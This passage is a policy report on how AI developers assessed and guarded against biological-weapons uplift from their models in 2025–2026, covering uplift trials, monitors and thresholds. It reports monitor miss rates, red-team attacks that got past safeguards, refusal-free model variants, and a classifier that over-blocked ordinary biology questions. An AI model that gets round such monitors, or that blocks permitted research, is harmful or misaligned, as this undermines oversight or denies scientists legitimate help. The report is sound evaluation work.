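A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject online, operate a web browser and run code on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was treating the launch as High as a precaution.

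OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT agent was slightly better. It argued that each recent improvement might look minor, but together they could take a model over the threshold.

ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than earlier models, and even the older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the 42% median for 19 scientists with doctorates. Signature Science, a national security research company, had experts test whether the model could help design new threats, and they found it was not significantly more helpful than existing resources.

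The best evidence of a real change came from SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks. Its testers found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, and about as well on other tasks. On ten very hard questions of the first kind, ChatGPT agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. The test was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer model. A model with a 15% chance on each question, equal to o3's average, would get four or more right about 5% of the time.

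Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They said less experienced people would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced user back by months. The High threshold concerns novices, but this evidence was stronger for more experienced users. OpenAI said it had also prepared safeguards against misuse by experts.

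### What OpenAI added

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about biology that could be used for good or harm. Two monitors check every conversation. The first flags anything related to biology, and the second, a reasoning model, decides whether an answer is safe to show. Human reviewers can ban users and, in extreme cases, OpenAI may report them to the police. The company also planned a less restricted version for vetted institutions working in areas such as biodefence.

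Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI published error rates for its monitors. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and 35% of the examples it flagged were harmless. The rates for ordinary conversations could be very different. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch more dangerous answers even though this meant blocking some safe ones. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that each worked across many different requests, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind all seven.

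OpenAI also ran an uplift trial with the safeguards on. The participants had backgrounds in science or technology but not in biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one subject, participants averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

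OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. Its published margins of error give a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +15 percentage points for the first subject and −13 to +11 for the second, so a moderate effect was still possible. The safeguards were on, as in RAND's 2024 trial, so the result is somewhat reassuring about the finished product but is little evidence about the underlying model.

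*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the launch, pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards. Previously, OpenAI could argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence, and recommended the approach to other developers.

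### GPT-5 and the Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) justified the decision in almost the same words used for ChatGPT agent. But SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had released as below High and still described that way in August, so a higher test score cannot explain the different treatment. OpenAI had decided in July that it could no longer rule out High capability in its best system, and GPT-5's results gave it no reason to be less cautious. It later classified GPT-5.5 as High too, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the documentation for another High model.

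This comparison included the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In the version used for Beam, 172 of the 279 questions include images, so a model that reads only text can be tested on only the other 107.

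In SecureBio's results in OpenAI's system card, human experts scored 22.6% on the full test, gpt-5-thinking 41.4% and o3 42.0%. On the questions without images, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.0%, o3 44.8% and xAI's Grok 4 45.8%. These differences are too small to rank the three models. A version of gpt-5-thinking without refusals scored 37.7% on the full test, so two versions of one model differed by more than the best models from different companies did.

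The question format also changed over the summer. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used an older version in which each question had a single correct answer and people averaged 40%. For GPT-5, it switched to a harder version in which several answers could be correct, and the experts' median was 22.1%. A score of 45% would be slightly above the human average on the old version but about twice the experts' median on the new one. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed on the harder version. For example, on a question with four options and no partial credit, a random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right if exactly one option is correct, but only a one-in-15 chance if any combination might be.

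Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cited a version of this test in 2025, but the results do not explain why they raised their safeguards when they did. Models were already beating the human scores before any of the new safeguards were introduced, and ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 did not clearly score higher than o3.

### Google DeepMind's changing assessment

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and sets an alert threshold below each one to give itself time to respond. In mid-2025, a model would reach the first critical level for CBRN weapons if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. The baseline was someone who did not use generative AI.

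On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold and that the company could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. This conclusion relied mainly on the model's general capabilities and on 15 expert red-teamers, eight of them from inside the company. The experts estimated how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chances of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chances without AI varied, but they judged that Deep Think provided substantial uplift over web searches at some stages of an attack.

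This survey addressed real risk more directly than a virology quiz, but it collected opinions and did not measure anyone's performance. Google DeepMind did not publish the experts' figures. In preliminary results, its outside testers found that the model sometimes made mistakes only an expert would notice.

Google DeepMind released Deep Think with systems to block dangerous answers, automated and human checks for misuse, and the ability to disable accounts. In an internal safety case, the company argued that these measures dealt with the risks it had identified, and a company council reviewed the safety case before the launch. The model's weights already had the level of protection from theft that the policy required.

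In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. Within about three months, Google DeepMind had thus settled the kind of question that Anthropic left open for Claude Opus 4, but it did not give the analysis behind its conclusion.

Google had also rewritten the threshold in September. The new version covers people with low to medium resources and depends on whether the model's help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Under this definition, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it scored higher than Deep Think on some tests of laboratory biology and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test.

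Google DeepMind had evidence for the lower rating. Expert red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time, and outside testers found that it gave minimal help to people with less technical training and sometimes made them do worse. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices. But the evidence and the definition changed at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the lower rating.

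Google DeepMind's was one of the few cases in which a developer's published estimate of the danger went down. The company kept its safeguards on as a precaution, which suggests that the safeguards, once built, no longer depended on the estimate.

### xAI and Meta

In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a policy of refusing requests that showed "clear intent" to threaten severe harm, with an emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. xAI put the policy in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and found that this greatly reduced harmful answers. It acknowledged that a model often can't tell malice from curiosity.

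A policy based on intent offers little protection against someone who hides their intent when asking a dangerous question. OpenAI tried to withhold detailed laboratory help from the general public whatever the reason for asking, which stops more attackers but also denies help to more biologists. The difference in policy did not reflect a clear difference in the models' knowledge of biology. In SecureBio's tests, Grok 4, a related xAI model, did about as well as gpt-5-thinking on text-only virology, somewhat better on molecular biology, and worse on the hardest biology questions.

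Meta's clearest public position was still its 2024 judgement that releasing Llama 3's weights carried a low risk.

### The gpt-oss models

On 5 August, between the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its monitors and account bans could not prevent misuse of downloaded copies, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous other people could make the models.

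*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further to stop it refusing dangerous requests and make it as capable as possible in biology. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This was a much more demanding test than checking whether the released version refused harmful questions.

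In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's question tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model from China. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training, and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

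OpenAI's testing gives good reasons to accept this judgement. The company used its best training methods and showed them to three outside reviewers, including SecureBio and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked most urgent. As a result, it added more training data on faulty protocols and a new test that could not have been in the model's training data. The comparison with other open models also tended to overstate the relative risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the other models the same extra training.

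But the first conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High, because OpenAI reasoned that the retrained gpt-oss was mostly no better than o3. Two days later, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High, although SecureBio had found that model similar to o3 too. If models at about o3's level might be High, the fact that gpt-oss was no better than o3 is weak evidence that it was safely below the threshold.

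OpenAI also seems to have used a different burden of proof for the two models. It put safeguards on ChatGPT agent because it could not rule out the danger, but released gpt-oss because its tests had not shown that the model reached High. As with Llama 3, the looser standard applied to a release that nobody could reverse. The likely reason is that a precautionary High label on ChatGPT agent meant extra monitoring and some mistaken refusals, while the same label on gpt-oss would probably have meant not releasing it.

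The second conclusion, that gpt-oss added little to existing open models, became easier to defend during the assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Other developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found came close to gpt-oss in biology. These better alternatives reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that small steps can add up when developers judge releases this way. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had given the same kind of buildup as its reason for adding safeguards to ChatGPT agent. Wallace and colleagues also listed reasons their tests might have missed some of the danger, such as small training sets and simple software tools, and called their results noisy.

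Wallace and colleagues' work also raised doubts about filtering training data, a proposed safeguard for open models. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. Reducing the data apparently achieved little, so an attacker might gain little by restoring it, but the researchers did not test that.

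### Do closed safeguards matter if open models catch up?

If open models soon match the protected ones, an attacker can use an open model while legitimate biologists put up with the refusals. Events in 2025 partly supported this objection. OpenAI released o3 in April, and by August it had published the weights of a model that a well-funded group could bring close to o3's level in biology. A novice could not do that, but only one group would need to do it and share the result. People had already published versions of other open models with the refusals removed.

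Safeguards on a closed model help only with capabilities that open models don't yet have. In the summer of 2025, published tests suggested that the gap between closed and open models was fairly small, because ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 scored close to o3 on many of them. ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage was in gathering and combining sources, and a developer could also give an open model a browser.

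A delay of a few months can still be useful. Each new closed model may have more dangerous abilities than the last, and its safeguards keep those abilities from the public until open models catch up. OpenAI assumed in its threat model that an attacker would need help for weeks or months, so a temporary barrier could delay a project or force someone to rely on a weaker model. The delay is most useful if governments use it to strengthen defences that work whatever model an attacker uses. In its June notice, OpenAI called for stronger DNA synthesis screening and better detection of new pathogens, and warned that other organisations might not take the same precautions.

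Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could eventually reach High if progress continued. At that point, safeguards on closed models would still prevent misuse of those models but would reduce the total risk much less.

### Did the developers follow one another?

The table compares the decisions from June to December 2025.

| Developer and model | Date | Threshold or policy | Main evidence | Burden of proof | Measures |
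|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" | Small gains over earlier models, SecureBio's tests, expert opinion | Danger not ruled out | Refusals, two monitors, account bans |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | Could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" in causing mass casualties | Estimates by 15 expert red-teamers, general capabilities | Danger not ruled out | Blocked answers, monitoring, account bans |
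| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | Same as ChatGPT agent | Worst-case training, comparisons with o3 and open models | Danger not shown | Filtered data and refusals, weights released |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | 7 August | Same as ChatGPT agent | Scores close to o3's | Danger not ruled out | High safeguards |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | September | "Clear intent" to threaten severe harm | Tests of harmful answers | Depends on the user's request | Refusals, system prompt |
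| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November | Uplift causing additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Red-teaming, question tests, outside trials | Judged below the threshold | Safeguards kept |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took precautionary measures within 11 weeks, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have copied Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentioned Anthropic's measures alongside OpenAI's June warning. Once one company had adopted stronger safeguards, its competitors could do the same with less fear of losing customers, and releasing a similar model without such safeguards would have looked careless.

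But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started preparing earlier. OpenAI said that the safeguards for ChatGPT agent built on more than a year of work. Google DeepMind had published its framework in May 2024, and its alert for Deep Think came from its own red-teaming. The three companies' models were also improving at about the same time, so similar policies could have led them to similar decisions independently. Anthropic's example could have affected how soon its competitors acted and how they explained their actions, but no public document shows that it changed a decision.

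Even if the companies decided separately, they relied on much of the same evidence. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test and the opinions of biosecurity specialists. An error in the test, or a mistaken assumption shared by the specialists about what novices can do, could have affected all three assessments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of danger than three separate experiments would have been, especially as none of them had concluded that its model had crossed the threshold.

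## Trials with novices, 2026

A trial that began on 26 June 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether chatbots could help beginners with physical laboratory work, which the planning trials of 2024 had left out. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. About half could use the best chatbots then available, and the rest had only the internet. The trial started eight days after OpenAI warned that its next models might reach High capability in biology, and it ran for eight weeks. During that time, OpenAI and Google DeepMind launched models that they treated as potentially dangerous.

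Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial and published the results in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks. The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems they solved at a computer.

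### How the laboratory trial worked

Active Site's participants attempted five tasks that modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus as a stand-in. Three of them formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught laboratory safety and told participants what to achieve, but not how. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and work out why an attempt had failed. They could try as often as they liked.

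Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. However, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were closer to the people with basic scientific training described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds than to the general public.

An independent statistician randomly assigned people to the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site registered the main outcome before the participants started. It blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

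The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked dangerous answers. These included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, and GPT-5, which was available for the last two weeks. The trial therefore tested some of the models that companies had put under stricter safeguards.

### Nine people out of 153

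Only nine people completed the core sequence, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. A difference of one person does not show that the chatbots made people perform worse.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group | AI result as a multiple of internet result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
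| Completed the cell culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| Statistical model, core sequence | – | – | 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
| Statistical model, typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The results also do not show that the chatbots made no difference. The confidence interval for the core sequence allows for AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of the internet group's 6.6%, or raising it to about 17%. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in the test Hong and colleagues used.

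Active Site had expected far more people to finish. It planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. At the rates it observed, it calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, therefore claimed only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

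Romero-Severson and colleagues had recommended testing people on tasks that almost nobody can finish unaided, so that any help from AI would be easy to see. Active Site's trial showed a drawback of that advice, which is that when few people finish a task even with help, researchers have very few successes to compare.

### The estimate of 1.4 times per task

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that the effects of AI on the tasks are related but not identical, so results from one task inform the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main comparison happens to have the same upper limit, though it was calculated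 differently.

A credible interval gives the probability that the true figure lies within it, which people often wrongly think a confidence interval does. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% chance that AI helps with such a task. That leaves about a one in seven chance that AI makes no difference or gets in the way.

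This analysis is more informative than comparing four people with five, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Hong and colleagues ran it because so few people had finished, and researchers who choose an analysis after the fact can unintentionally pick one that makes the result more interesting. Hong and colleagues also tried other versions of the model and got broadly similar overall estimates.

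In the same model, people with AI were 1.32 times as likely to complete all three tasks in the core sequence. Multiplying the 1.42 across the three tasks would give about 2.9. The gains did not simply multiply because AI seemed to help more with some tasks than with others, and a person with the skill to complete one task was probably more likely to complete the next.

### Where the chatbots seemed to help

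The clearest gain was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. More people in the AI group succeeded, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Excluding dropouts can mislead, however, if the dropouts differed between the groups. The 128 were split evenly, 64 in each group, which is mildly reassuring but does not rule out the problem.

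More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a mentor or a chatbot, although specialists had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Some of what experts call tacit knowledge may therefore be hard to convey in text but possible to learn from video.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four. In a model that took the order of the steps into account, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks, since someone who gets further in that time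 may be more likely to finish eventually.

Between the second and the last week, participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with chatbots became less convinced that theirs had. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a chatbot. All the participants had taken a four-hour course in using chatbots before the trial, but Hong and colleagues thought more training might have produced better results. The trial could not distinguish gaps in what the chatbots could explain from the novices' lack of skill in questioning them.

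### Large gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave novices problems that required no laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Most did only one task, and those who did more either had AI for all of them or for none. The problems came from eight sets of tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

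Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the tests, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with AI to experts who had only the internet, and the novices did better on three. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices. Some participants, though novices in biology, also had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

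SecureBio had also helped create the virology test that the AI companies used in their 2025 assessments, so the study is not an entirely independent check on those assessments. But the companies had reported the models' own scores on the test, while Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had AI with novices who did not.

The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, which explains much of the contrast with the laboratory trial. On a question test, the model can supply the entire answer, and a novice who copies it will often do better than one who tries to improve it. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get a useful reply. A test question already contains that description, usually written by an expert who knows the right technical terms. Scale AI acknowledged that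 participants would still have to turn what they learned into real-world action.

Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice at the start of an experiment can ruin everything that follows. If a project depends on ten independent decisions and a chatbot gives the right advice on each 90% of the time, the chance that all its advice is right is only about 35%, although a test score of 90% would look excellent. People can try again, but they first have to find out which decision was wrong.

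Part of the gap between the two studies arises because the possible ratio was limited in one of them. In Active Site's internet group, 55.3% completed the cell culture task. Even if everyone in the AI group had completed it, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high, so a figure of 4.16 was impossible for that task. Comparing 4.16 with 1.42 therefore does not show that AI helps about three times as much at a computer as at a lab bench.

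Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of the time let through much of this information, at least when people asked about test problems. It does not show that participants could have got step-by-step help with a weapon.

### Wrong advice and tacit knowledge

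After Active Site published its results, some people argued that a lack of tacit knowledge had held the novices back, while others argued that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. A more accurate chatbot would help little if the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, but it could help a lot if the obstacle was bad advice.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the chatbots. The paper concentrated on a core task that began at a computer, where participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work. A good chatbot should have been able to help with this planning, since it required no manual skill.

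According to the trial's original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for the task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so 44 people appeared to have known what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it.

The notebooks showed that many people whom Active Site had recorded as correct had requested several possible materials, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes were 41% of these 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

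The 41% is the most favourable estimate of how well the novices' hands-on work went, because the people with bad plans might also have made practical mistakes, and those who chose a good plan may have been more capable in general. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so tacit knowledge, or something else about the practical work, remained a substantial barrier.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the chatbots often gave wrong answers at this stage. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

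### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes found in older models, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. Both changes should help novices in particular. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that future trials could find more uplift.

By a rough calculation, if a better chatbot had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone would have followed the advice and that the people with bad plans were as good at practical work as the rest. The task was also only one of three in the core sequence. Even if the number of people completing the whole sequence had doubled too, from four to eight, it would have been below the 13 needed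 for a significant result.

A repeat of the trial with newer models could therefore miss an important improvement. Researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. That is more than three times as many as Active Site had. They could also give people more time, or choose tasks of intermediate difficulty, so that more people would finish.

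No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published. On 6 November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. The evidence that newer models would help more therefore consists of better answers and higher test scores. The same kind of evidence had led people to expect a large effect from 2025 models.

The lack of a newer trial is due more to time than to money. The Active Site trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the Active Site study, estimated that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR thought that later trials could be quicker because researchers had learned how to run them, and that AI companies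 could pool money to pay for them.

### Whether the result loosened any safeguards

Developers could cite the trial as an argument for relaxing the safeguards on the models it had tested. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4, it treated a gain of up to 2.8 times as acceptable, a figure it had originally intended for a more realistic test than a written exercise. The upper limit of Active Site's estimates, 2.62, is below that figure. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic had compared average scores for written plans, while Active Site compared how many people completed laboratory tasks. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Still, the trial was some evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold, a possibility Anthropic had been unable to rule out in May 2025.

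It is unclear whether any developer or government acted on this argument. Google DeepMind took into account early results from a laboratory trial with novices, possibly this one, when it rated Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold in November 2025, but it kept the model's safeguards on.

Anthropic did loosen its biology safeguards in August 2026, but the reason it gave was to widen access for researchers. The Hindustan Times reports that the classifiers on its newer model, Claude Fable 5, had blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update reduced these mistaken blocks by about 85%. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could help someone develop a biological weapon. A company relaxing its safeguards because of a reassuring trial would be unlikely to argue that its model had become more capable. The update also may not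 have weakened protection, since a more accurate classifier can allow more harmless questions while still blocking dangerous ones.

The Hindustan Times reports that by autumn 2026 the UK government had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, both to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons.

Hong and colleagues warned that their result might not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because newer biology-specific tools made fewer errors and people were likely to get better at using AI. They wanted policy to change with repeated measurements rather than depend on a single result from one year's models. By the time they published, developers had released newer models, so relaxing the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 would have had little bearing on the systems that worried people most.

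A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute measured how far the trial's result changed people's minds. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%.

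The sample of virologists was small, but their error raises doubts about some of the evidence that developers used in 2025. Google DeepMind had relied heavily on experts' estimates of how much Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would help an attacker. If specialists tend to overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory, with or without AI, such estimates may be too high. Specialists might overestimate novices because, after years of practice, they forget how hard a technique was to learn.

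Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a disease outbreak caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Because such an outbreak would do so much harm, a fall of that size would give a government little reason to drop a precaution.

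The forecasters expected a positive result to matter more. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median forecast of the chance of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. But most did not expect such a result. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

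## New thresholds and reported misuse, 2026

In February 2026, the same month Active Site published its laboratory trial, Anthropic rewrote the policy under which it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The old policy tied each threshold to a fixed set of safeguards. The new one still has thresholds but attaches fewer fixed obligations to them. In June, Anthropic judged that its best model could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for such attackers. In September, it reported that working scientists had used its older models for research that could support biological weapons.

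### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic announced the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), where it admitted that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. It gave the example of biology, where its models now passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial, apparently Active Site's, to get better evidence, but called the results ambiguous, especially because developers had more powerful models by the time such studies ended.

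Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, while unsure whether the model had reached one, so it had little evidence to persuade others to do the same.

Anthropic's other reasons were that it thought the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's assessment that full protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to carry out those industry-wide measures alone.

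This argument has some force, since an attacker can try another company's model if one company refuses to help. But any developer could use it to justify skipping almost any expensive safeguard. Anthropic feared that careless companies would set the pace if careful ones paused, but acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) commits the company to delaying development or release in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A biological finding alone therefore never obliges Anthropic to delay a model, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

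Anthropic must explain a biological finding in the report it publishes every three to six months. The report must cover whether its models have crossed the thresholds, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic argues that a high risk is acceptable mainly because other companies' models are also dangerous, its board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

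### CB-1 and CB-2

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Known types | New types that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19 |
| Users | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
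| What the model can do | Significantly help them obtain or make a weapon and use it | Replace scarce expertise, so that the team need not recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| Its recommendation for all developers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security against theft |

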